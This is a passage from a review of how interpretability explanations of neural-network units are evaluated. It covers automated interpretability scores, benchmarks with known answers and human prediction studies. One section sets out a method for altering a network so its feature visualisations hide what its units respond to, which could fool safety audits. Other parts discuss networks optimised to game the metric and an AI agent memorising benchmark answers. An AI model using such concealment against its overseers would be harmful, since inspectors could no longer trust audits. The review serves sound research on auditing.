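Δ(q) = (average of f(q, e) over E⁺) − (average of f(q, e) over E⁻)

If q⁺ is the correct answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ( [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)] / α ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

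A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. The constant α controls how confident the program is. The researchers set it to 0.16 using the human scores of 5% of the units, and they fitted nothing else to the human data. (The paper prints α as a multiplier, but p could then never exceed about 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99. The program presumably divides by it.)

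Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. The two differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so p = σ(0.4/0.16) = σ(2.5), or about 0.92.

The formula gives full credit for answering by exclusion. If q⁺ resembled both sets equally, its difference would be 0. If q⁻ clearly belonged with the weakly activating images, its difference might be −0.4, and p would again be 0.92, even though the program had no evidence of what activates the unit. People can also answer this way, so the MIS shares this weakness with the human test but is no worse at predicting human scores because of it.

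The calculation is fast because the program needs to run the photographs through a network only once to get the activations of all its units, and it can store DreamSim's numbers for each photograph. Scoring all of a network's units took less than an hour on average on one graphics processor.

### How well the score predicts people's answers

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared the MIS with the human scores from the 2023 study of nine vision models and found a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Each human score comes from about 30 answers and contains random error, so even a perfect measure would not correlate perfectly with it. The researchers simulated this error and estimated that the highest achievable correlation was about 0.82. The existing human data can therefore hardly show that another measure is better, and the researchers acknowledge that testing improvements may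 require more human answers.

The result depends on the similarity model. With two older models, LPIPS and DISTS, the correlations across units were only about 0.5 and 0.7.

For whole models, the correlation between the MIS and human scores was 0.98, but a measure that only detected which trials were harder could also achieve a high correlation. The comparison has 14 points instead of nine because the 2023 study tested two models in several settings, presumably those with less extreme photographs. People scored around 80% on all nine models in the standard test and much lower in the harder settings.

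The rank correlation of 0.94 is more reassuring. It would have averaged only about 0.74 if the MIS had placed the five extra settings correctly at the bottom and ordered the nine models at random, so the MIS must also have reproduced much of the order of the nine models.

The researchers also tested predictions about units that people had not yet judged. From GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they took the 42 such units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The highest group averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in one and 0.59 in the other. They recruited 236 people to take the usual test. People did significantly better on the units with the highest MIS than on randomly chosen units, and significantly worse on those with the lowest. The human scores were close to the predicted ones, with a correlation of 0.85 across the new units.

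Using only extreme units makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but it also tests whether the program's highest scores are errors. Selecting the highest of thousands of scores tends to pick out those that are too high by mistake. If the program often gave high scores to units that confuse people, many of those units would have been selected and people would have scored well below 0.99, which they did not. However, both networks were among the nine for which the researchers already had human data, so the experiment tested new units but not new models.

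### What the score found in 835 models

The researchers then calculated the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The models' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so most of the difference between models came from their worst units. In some models the scores formed two separate groups, one of them just above 0.5, where the program did little better than chance. An average over the whole model hides this low-scoring group, which would also have been hard to describe from a human study of 84 units.

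More accurate models tended to have lower MIS. The correlation between MIS and ImageNet accuracy was −0.54 in the paper's figure and −0.5 in its text, so accuracy accounts for roughly 25% to 30% of the variation in MIS between models. Many of the 835 models are variants of the same designs, so they provide weaker evidence than 835 independent models would.

Human studies have compared too few models to settle how a model's accuracy relates to its interpretability, although Colin and colleagues found correlations about as strong as those for the MIS. People may well find more accurate models somewhat harder to understand, but DreamSim might also miss what the images for these models' units have in common. Even a small bias would matter, because the model averages span only 11 points.

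The MIS can also estimate how a network's interpretability changes during training, which would hardly be possible with human tests. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. Its average MIS was already above 0.5 before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. This is plausible, but nobody has tested people on the network at these different stages.

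Other results concern the structure of networks:

- Wider layers had more interpretable units, as one would expect if extra room reduces superposition. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation with relative width was 0.94. But the researchers calculated it from the averages of five groups of layers, which hides most of the variation between individual layers. They also warn that width goes together with other properties, such as depth.
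- Scores were high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth.
- Linear and convolutional layers scored slightly higher than layers that only rescale activations.

The researchers also tried the MIS on sparse autoencoders. Units in one layer of GoogLeNet averaged 0.912, and features from autoencoders trained on that layer scored about the same. In a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 for the original units to as much as 0.922 for the features. The benefit of learned features may therefore depend on how clear the original units are. The forced-choice test with extreme images may also be too easy to reveal improvements in a layer that already scores above 0.9.

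### A language model as the judge of image features

Bills and colleagues' autointerpretability score measures how well a language model can predict activations from a written description. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, adapts it to images. The method divides each photograph into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model describes the texture, shapes and colours in every square. Gemma, a language model, writes a description of a feature using the captions and the feature's activation in each square of five photographs that strongly activate it. Gemma then uses this description to predict the activation in every square of ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random, from their captions.

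As a check, the researchers shuffled the captions, which reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero. The captions therefore contain relevant information, but they leave out much of what is visible. A low score can come from a poor caption, description or prediction, as well as from a confusing feature.

The researchers compared the score with people's answers in their small study of two features, one for branches and one for water. They used answers from 16 participants, after excluding five others whose descriptions were very vague or missing. The participants saw the photographs instead of captions and rated each square as low, medium or high.

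Across 14 photographs, the correlation between Gemma's accuracy and people's accuracy on the same photograph was 0.62. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with close agreement and with almost none. Another six photographs were left out because the feature was inactive everywhere in them and no correlation could be calculated.

Even a precise correlation of this kind would show only that photographs that are hard for Gemma are also hard for people. To replace human judges, the score has to identify which features people understand, and two features are too few to test that. Some of the agreement between Gemma and the participants may also arise because both did better on water than on the other feature.

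| Feature | Gemma | Participants (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma predicted both features better than the average participant, although it read captions instead of seeing the pictures. Most participants had correctly named branches or water as the concept, so the difficulty seems to lie in turning a description into 160 separate ratings, which a language model can do without getting tired. A high automatic score may therefore overestimate what people can do with the same explanation. However, seven of the 16 participants were better at recognising absence than Gemma, which correctly predicted no activation in four of the six photographs where the feature was inactive.

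### When automatic measures disagree

A researcher who relies on automatic measures has to choose one, and the choice can determine the result. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated several measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, and most pairs of measures were only weakly or moderately correlated. The autointerpretability score was not closely related to Pach and colleagues' Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a unit's activating images are. The two scores also ranked features and neurons differently in the last layer of a DINO model, where the neurons had the higher Monosemanticity Score (0.060 against 0.050) but the features had the higher autointerpretability score (0.35 against 0.28).

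Part of this disagreement probably comes from the formula for the Monosemanticity Score. Chiaburu and colleagues used it exactly as Pach and colleagues printed it, in the version that gives rarely active units low scores. The results fit this explanation. The three types of autoencoder kept about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their features active, and the score fell in that order in all nine combinations of vision model and dataset. The autointerpretability score, by contrast, was highest for the sparsest type in six of the nine. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence that interpretability has several independent aspects, but it does show how easily an unvalidated measure can mislead.

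In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) compared automatic and human evaluation. They tested three saliency methods, which mark the pixels that most influenced a network's decision, on a network that recognises facial expressions. For each method, they hid all but the highest-ranked pixels of a face and gradually revealed more, from 5% to 60% of the image. The 62 participants judged whether the face looked happy or angry. For the automatic evaluation, the network classified the same partly hidden faces.

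When the methods were ranked by people's accuracy, guided backpropagation consistently came first, layerwise relevance propagation second and the plain gradient last. The differences were clearest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Ranking by the network's accuracy gave no stable order, and the plain gradient sometimes came first.

Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic metrics do not represent what is useful to people. Their experiment supports this for one network, three methods and ten faces. But the network's accuracy depends on whether the visible pixels contain what it uses, while people's accuracy depends on whether they can recognise an expression from those pixels. A method that draws clear outlines of mouths and eyes would help people even if the network relied on something else. The human ranking was more stable, but that does not make it a better measure of what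 the network computes.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would change a model's decision. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven automatic metrics with people's ratings of such explanations. On one dataset, people were less satisfied with explanations that scored higher on diversity, while on another they were more satisfied with them. Satisfaction ratings are a weaker standard than correct predictions, but the reversal shows that a metric validated in one setting may not work in another.

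The MIS has much better support than any of these metrics, because it imitates a specific human test and its developers compared it with people on hundreds of units. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, an earlier version of the saliency study, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) argued that automatic evaluation is scalable and reproducible, but of limited use until researchers know how it relates to human understanding. Researchers know how the MIS relates to human understanding for nine models, tested with ImageNet photographs and the forced-choice test.

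### Should networks be trained to score well?

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel argue that researchers can optimise whatever they can measure at scale. They want a differentiable version of the MIS, one for which a program can calculate how each weight in the network affects the score. Researchers could then train networks to be interpretable as well as accurate. Without such a measure, they can't optimise interpretability the way they optimise accuracy, which programs already measure millions of times during training. Even without training on the score, researchers could use it to compare explanation methods in an afternoon and reserve human tests for the most promising ones.

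In their impact statement, the same researchers warn that optimisation could produce models that "ace our metric" but make decisions people still can't follow. If users trusted such a model because of its high score, the metric would have reduced safety.

The warning is plausible because the MIS is based on very little of a unit's behaviour. For each unit, the program uses the 200 photographs that activate it most and the 200 that activate it least, out of about 1.28 million. Training on the MIS could make these 400 images look distinctive while the unit responded in complicated ways to the other 99.97%. Nothing in ordinary training favours such units, so the correlation with people's scores in ordinary networks is little help in predicting how often they would appear in a network trained on the MIS.

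Optimisation could also make a network simpler in an undesirable way. The ResNet-50 reached its highest MIS after one epoch, when its accuracy was still low. Strongly rewarding a high MIS might keep a network's units at this stage, as detectors of colours and simple shapes. People would understand these units, so the units would also score well in a human test. The network might then be less accurate, or it might keep its accuracy by combining the simple units in ways that no test of individual units would reveal.

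A network could even give many units the same easy meaning. If 500 units all responded to blue skies, each could score close to 1. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes a test that could detect this. It replaces human participants with similarity models such as DreamSim in two odd-one-out tasks. One measures whether the images that activate a single unit look alike. The other makes this comparison across units to estimate how many distinct concepts they cover. The method needs no written descriptions, so researchers could also apply it to biological data that are hard to put into words. However, the published abstract, from a vision science conference, gives no results or comparison with human answers.

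Optimising a score from a language model also risks favouring explanations that only a machine can use. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues' descriptions with several weighted concepts score well but are hard for people to apply. Gemma's lead over the participants suggests that a language model can already use descriptions as simple as "water" better than people can. If researchers kept revising explanations to help the language model, this gap could widen while the score rose.

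Explanations can also exploit the weaknesses of human judges, for example by looking clear while leaving out half of what a unit does, so the human test is not infallible either. But the automatic score matters only as an estimate of what people understand, so its errors add to those of the human test.

It is safer to train for properties that tend to make units understandable and use the test only for evaluation. Colin and colleagues recommend training objectives that keep features local, since this property best predicted people's clicking scores, and that bring a model's broad categories closer to people's judgements of similarity. Because this training would not aim directly at a forced-choice test or the MIS, a rise in either would be better evidence of real improvement.

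### What repeated human checks would have to show

Correlation with human scores is not enough to justify optimising an automatic measure. Suppose training raises a network's average MIS from 0.85 to 0.95, but people score 80% both before and after. The MIS might still rank the units within each network correctly and keep its correlation of 0.80, even though optimising it did not improve people's scores. A human check therefore has to compare the change in the MIS with the change in people's scores.

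Such a check would be affordable. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the 2023 pilot study, detecting a five-point improvement 80% of the time requires about 140 units from each network. With 30 answers per unit and the 2023 study's pay of $2.79 for 40 trials, participants would cost about $300 per network, before fees and discarded answers. Researchers could run the check after every training run whose results they want to publish, though not after every training step.

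The choice of units also matters. Researchers can use a random sample to check whether the average is right, and the units with the highest automatic scores to check whether optimisation has produced units that score well but confuse people. The follow-up experiment on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 included both groups, but researchers would have to repeat it on newer architectures and on networks trained to have a high MIS.

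At least some of the human trials should also differ from those the program imitates. If the MIS rises because the network is easier to understand, people should also do better with photographs from the middle of the activation range, with wrong answers that closely resemble the right one, and with partly covered images. If people improve only on extreme pairs, the network scores higher on the test but is not much easier to understand.

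Researchers have not yet done the basic validation of language models that judge image features. They would need human scores for roughly 150 randomly chosen features to estimate a correlation of about 0.6 between the model's scores and people's to within 0.1. They would also have to report people's average score next to the model's, since a model can rank features correctly and still overestimate how well people understand every one of them. At 25 minutes for two features, one person would need about 31 hours to complete the task for all 150, so researchers would have to divide the features among many participants or find a shorter task.

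## Can a benchmark catch an explanation that convinces people but is false?

Researchers check automatic scores against human ones, but a false explanation can convince people too. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computes, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two studies that explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they proposed contradictory mechanisms, so at least one must be false.

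Human prediction tests can catch some convincing but false explanations, because they compare people's beliefs about a unit with its real activations. But they can't show whether an explanation holds for inputs that the test leaves out. The main alternative is a benchmark in which researchers build the function or network themselves, so they know what a correct explanation would be.

### Altering a network to mislead its viewers

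In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) changed networks so that the units' feature visualisations were unrelated to how the units respond to photographs. In one example, they used GoogLeNet's class outputs for feathers and doughnuts to build a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has the feature visualisation of a doughnut.

The method relies on a small added classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three further units use it as a switch:

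B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph, so E stays at 0 throughout and the optimisation produces a doughnut.

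The classifier correctly classified 99.49% of the images it had not seen in training. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every class output a false visualisation in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could swap the visualisations of different classes or make a unit's visualisation resemble the Mona Lisa. On photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the altered network gave the same answer as the original 98.6% of the time.

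Their other method needs no classifier and instead relies on feature visualisations activating units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added filters to a ResNet-50 that output zero for natural images but respond to these unusually strong patterns. All 512 units in one layer then had almost identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both methods require someone who has access to the network and intends to deceive. An inspector who knew about a particular trick could easily look for it. Geirhos and colleagues present the methods mainly as proof that visualisations can be independent of a unit's normal behaviour. The methods could still matter in a safety audit, where the company that built the model may have a reason to hide something.

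Asking people whether visualisations look clear would not detect the alteration, since a doughnut looks equally clear whether or not it is the right explanation. The forced-choice test with photographs would detect it, because participants who saw doughnuts would have no reason to pick the feather photograph and their scores should fall to about 50%.

The same test could fail if someone manipulated the natural exemplars instead. Geirhos and colleagues note that the added filters could take effect for the top few per cent of photographs. The usual test takes both its reference images and its strongly activating query images from the very top of the ranking. Participants could score well by recognising the planted pattern without learning anything about how the unit responds to the other 95% or so of photographs.

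### Does the network process synthetic images like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar problem in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the "cat" output shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They took ten random classes, made ten visualisations of each, and calculated rank correlations between the activations that different images produce in each layer. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled the results:

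s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. If these are 0.23, 0.50 and 0.20, s is 0.1. A visualisation that the network processes like a typical photograph of the class scores 1, and one that has no more in common with that class than with any other scores 0.

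Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. A cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The scores rose only in the last third.

This could have happened because the synthetic images were unfamiliar. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff using two other sets of photographs, one containing only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, even these unfamiliar photographs resembled others from their own class more than the visualisations resembled photographs from their class. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

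Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Photographs of cats also share things like floors and furniture, and a visualisation could leave these out while still showing what the "cat" output detects. They accept that low-level details may differ, but they expect the network to process visualisations and photographs similarly in middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. The lack of similarity there is evidence against the method, but it comes from ten class outputs in one network and one way of making the images. Hidden units might give different results.

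Passing this check also does not prove that a visualisation is faithful. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but most viewers would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Predicting a function from its extremes

Knowing where a function is highest reveals little about its values elsewhere, a more basic problem that better images would not solve. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on the brightness x of an image, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The table gives the activations of two such units, which change linearly between the values shown.

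| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both units activate least for black and most for white, so feature visualisation would produce the same two images for both. But medium grey barely activates Unit 1 and strongly activates Unit 2. Someone who has only the two images must predict the same activation for medium grey in both units, and that prediction will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

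Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose an observer knows a function's highest and lowest values and one input that produces each. Always predicting the value halfway between them guarantees an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function, there is another function with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least this much on some input. This remains true if the observer knows that the function is a neural network, or that it never decreases. Knowing that it is convex (bowl-shaped) could at best halve the guaranteed error. In all these cases, the observer can't be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

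An observer can make reliable predictions for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input. An observer who knows a strict enough limit on how fast the function can change can also tell which extreme is closer. Showing more images doesn't solve the problem, because two functions can share their ten highest points and still differ near those points. The argument therefore also applies to natural exemplars.

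These results concern the worst case. They do not show that an observer will be wrong on most inputs, or that training often produces units as misleading as the pair in the table. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common such units are, but they note that very simple functions are enough to cause the problem.

The theory suggests that more linear units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units that people had already judged in the 2023 study of nine vision models. They measured how much the gradient changed direction as they optimised a photograph to activate each unit more strongly. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps tended to have higher interpretability scores (rank correlation −0.36). But the relation weakened over the full optimisation, and another measure of linearity was almost uncorrelated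 with people's scores (0.02), so this is only preliminary support.

### Why people still score above chance

The theorems are compatible with the result of Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, in which participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues explain that an observer's way of reading images may happen to match a particular unit. The theorems show only that there are other units with the same images for which this observer would be wrong, and the observer has no known way to tell in advance which kind of unit it is.

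People in the brightness example might assume that activation rises steadily from black to white. They would then do fairly well on units that behave this way and badly on the two in the table.

However, some functions occur in networks more often than others. The human experiments mostly used randomly chosen units, so above-chance scores are evidence that people's assumptions fit many of the units that training produces. This evidence applies only to similar units and inputs, and accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs.

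### One neuron, three apparent meanings

An explanation can also fail on another dataset, even if nobody has altered the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

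The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly in a collection of questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of songs. In a dataset from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who saw only one dataset could have confidently given an explanation that the other two would have contradicted.

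The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences from four datasets without knowing whether the sentences were top activating or random. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

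Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest several causes:

- Each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could usually tell from BERT's numbers which dataset a sentence came from.
- BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. The sentences furthest along almost any direction may therefore be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction itself does not represent that topic.
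- People differ in how readily they find patterns. One judge reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

Some directions did have a consistent relation to words. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. Even 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, so BERT does seem to have some directions with a stable meaning, though looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

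This illusion may be especially likely with the numbers that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which are coordinates of the state that BERT's layers pass to each other. A single coordinate of this kind need not mean anything. In vision models, by contrast, neurons matched far more concepts than random directions did.

A forced-choice test would miss a convincing but false explanation if all its examples came from one dataset. Participants who saw Quora questions about songs could easily pick another such question over a random one. But their explanation would not help them if the query sentences came from Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

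Patching the explanation after each failure would not be enough. Describing neuron 221 as "songs, dates or taking things out", for example, fits all three datasets but gives no basis for predicting what would happen in a fourth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good explanations are hard to modify in this way and should succeed on data that were not available when the explanations were written.

### FIND and functions with known answers

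Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, created more than 2,000 functions that imitate parts of neural networks. Because they wrote the functions, they could compare every explanation with the truth. FIND has four types of function:

- 1,000 numeric functions, such as straight lines and waves. Some have added noise, and others return nearly constant values within a short interval.
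- 1,000 functions that change text, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter.
- Functions that measure how closely a word relates to a concept, such as road transport. Some respond to two unrelated concepts, like a polysemantic unit.
- Functions that look up facts, such as a country's capital. Some have exceptions, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

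A language model called Vicuna produces the outputs for the last two types. The interpreter, the method under test, can run a function but can't look inside it. It chooses inputs, observes the outputs and writes a description. For numeric and text functions, it also writes a program that should reproduce the function's behaviour.

A program f̂ for a numeric function f passes if its relative error over inputs from −128 to 128 is below 0.1:

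E[(f(x) − f̂(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

A program for a text function must give exactly the right output for ten test inputs. To score a description in words, another language model reads it and picks which of three examples comes from the function. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The table shows results for GPT-4, the best of the four language models in the study. In some conditions, GPT-4 received ten example inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated.

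| Functions and scoring | Chooses its own inputs | Examples only | Examples, then its own inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, program | 33% | – | – |
| Text, program | 23% | – | – |
| Text, description | 82% | – | – |
| Concepts, description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts, description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

According to Schwettmann and colleagues, even the best interpreter failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often began by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders, so giving it a few relevant examples helped a lot. These results are for models from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better.

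For the same set of text functions, GPT-4's descriptions were good enough to pick out the right example 82% of the time, but its programs worked for only 23% of the functions. Programming mistakes may explain part of the gap, but a vague description was also often enough to rule out the wrong options, which came from other, randomly chosen functions. The forced-choice test with extreme photographs has the same weakness.

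GPT-4 also tended to miss small exceptions, and the scoring does not always penalise this. Suppose a function returns x, except between 0 and 20, where it returns about 0. A program that returns x everywhere has a relative error of only about 0.002 and passes. For facts with exceptions, two of the ten test questions concern the exception, so a description that leaves it out could still get eight right. A benchmark therefore needs test inputs on which a wrong explanation fails, as well as a known correct answer.

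### Networks with known mechanisms

FIND tests descriptions of what a function does but not of how it works inside. To test descriptions of how a network works inside, researchers need networks whose internal mechanisms they already know. A tool called Tracr can produce these by turning a short program into a transformer that carries it out. But most of the resulting weights are zero and no features are in superposition, so a method might succeed on these networks and fail on ordinary ones.

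Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic transformers by training 86 new networks to follow known mechanisms. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value from a different input and made the same replacement in the original program. The training rewarded the network when its output matched the program's, and penalised it if replacing components outside the intended mechanism changed its output. In the 16 main models, the outputs matched for every validation example, and replacing components outside the mechanism never changed the output.

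This allowed a clearer comparison of methods that search for a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task. One method, ACDC, did significantly better than a version of another, subnetwork probing (p ≈ .0004), although earlier tests hadn't made clear which was better. However, each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of these networks to test explanations of individual components. An agent receives a circuit and five input-output examples. It must assign each of the 163 components one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task. It can inspect activations and run interventions to test its ideas.

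| Model running the agent | Correct role | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

An agent that always chose the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The stronger models usually identified the overall task but described the components much less accurately, possibly because an agent can guess the task from the examples without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and that most failures came when the agents had to test them. Two language models graded the descriptions, and in a check of 68 descriptions they agreed substantially with human graders (kappa 0.76).

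Using newly built networks also prevents agents from remembering the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared the explanations of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 with those that human experts had written for real circuits. The two appeared to agree, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the circuits, and it could infer others from superficial clues. It is therefore risky to score agents against published explanations, which may also be wrong.

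*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests methods on five real language models. In one part of the benchmark, a method has to find where a model represents a variable that it should need for a task. The benchmark then changes the variable there and checks whether the output changes as expected. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, although people and language models had found features easier to interpret. A unit can therefore be easy to interpret without being a good place to intervene. The method that did best learned from examples of the variable, an advantage that sparse autoencoders do not have.

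*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to a competition based on this benchmark improved the results substantially by using non-linear functions to find the variables. More flexible functions may also make it easier to find a variable in a form that the network does not use, so the better results do not necessarily mean that the explanations are more faithful.

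### Which errors each approach catches

Benchmarks with known answers and benchmarks based on human prediction have largely different weaknesses. Known answers let researchers test whether an explanation is true, but only for functions they thought of building. Asking people to use an explanation to predict a unit's behaviour works on real units, although it checks the explanation only on the inputs in the test.

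| Error | Human prediction on real units | Known answers |
|---|---|---|
| The visualisation has nothing to do with photographs that activate the unit | Caught | Caught only if the benchmark includes such a unit |
| The explanation holds in only one dataset | Caught if the queries come from another dataset | Caught if the test inputs are varied enough |
| The explanation omits a rare exception | Usually missed | Caught if the test includes the exception |
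| The predictions are right but the mechanism is wrong | Missed | Caught if the mechanism is known |
| The method works only on artificial functions | Caught | Missed |
| The explanation is true but people can't use it | Caught | Missed unless people take the test |

Metrics that fail the sanity checks for written descriptions would weaken either approach.

A benchmark could add units with known behaviour to a real network. Geirhos and colleagues' altered networks show that this is possible with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the added units could have misleading visualisations or rare exceptions to their usual behaviour. Participants would judge the added units alongside randomly chosen original ones, without knowing which were which.

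The added units would show how often people do well with a false explanation. Suppose the benchmark counts an explanation as passing if people score at least 80% with it. If a share p of true explanations and a share q of false ones pass, and a share P passes among the original units, the estimated share of true explanations among the original units is

t = (P − q) / (p − q)

If p is 90%, q is 20% and P is 60%, then t is about 57%, and about one in seven of the explanations that passed would be false. This assumes that false explanations are as easy to detect for the original units as for the added ones. Researchers can plant only the kinds of error they already know about, so the actual number of false explanations could well be higher.

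The original units also need harder tests than usual, with reference and query images from different datasets and queries that cover the whole activation range. For written descriptions, the sampling method in *Beyond Top Activations* would help keep costs down. Testing claims about how a unit affects the network's output would still require interventions.

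## Do explanations that score well help people do anything with a model?

People who inspect a model usually want to predict what the whole model will decide, notice when it is wrong, or find out whether it has a hidden flaw. Scoring explanations of single units is useful for these tasks only if people given higher-scoring explanations also do the tasks better. Most human studies of these tasks have tested explanations of individual decisions, not units, so they provide only indirect evidence about unit scores.

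### Why understanding a unit may not be enough

A model's decision depends on many units. Suppose a decision depends on which of ten units are active, and a person judges each unit correctly 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the person will be right about all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This figure is a pessimistic estimate of how often they could predict the decision, because many decisions would stay the same despite a mistake about one unit. But the person also needs to know how the network combines the units, which exemplars don't show.

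To notice a model's errors, people need to know about both the model and the subject. Someone may correctly predict that a model will call a bird an Arctic tern without knowing whether the bird is one.

Finding a hidden flaw is also a search problem. In a forced-choice trial, the researchers choose the unit and supply an image that activates it, but an inspector has to search thousands of units and may not have any input that triggers the flaw.

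### Predicting a model's decisions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people with forward and counterfactual simulation, the two tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed. An explanation can easily give away the answer in such a test. LIME, for example, explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs, and its explanation includes the predicted output. Hase and Bansal took four precautions:

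- The explanations concerned different inputs from those on which participants were tested.
- Participants first made predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which provided a baseline.
- Half of the model's decisions were wrong, so that participants could not succeed by giving the true answer and assuming that the model agreed.
- Participants had to answer every question, which prevented an advantage for explanations that apply to only a few inputs.

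The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the decisions of a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or of one that estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's decision, then predicted its decision on an edited version of the input.

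Besides LIME, the study included Anchor, which gives a rule under which the decision will probably stay the same, and a prototype model, which shows the most similar known example. A fourth method edits the input step by step until the decision changes, and a composite combined all four. Before seeing explanations, participants answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose afterwards, with 95% margins of error. The last two columns group the same answers by type of test.

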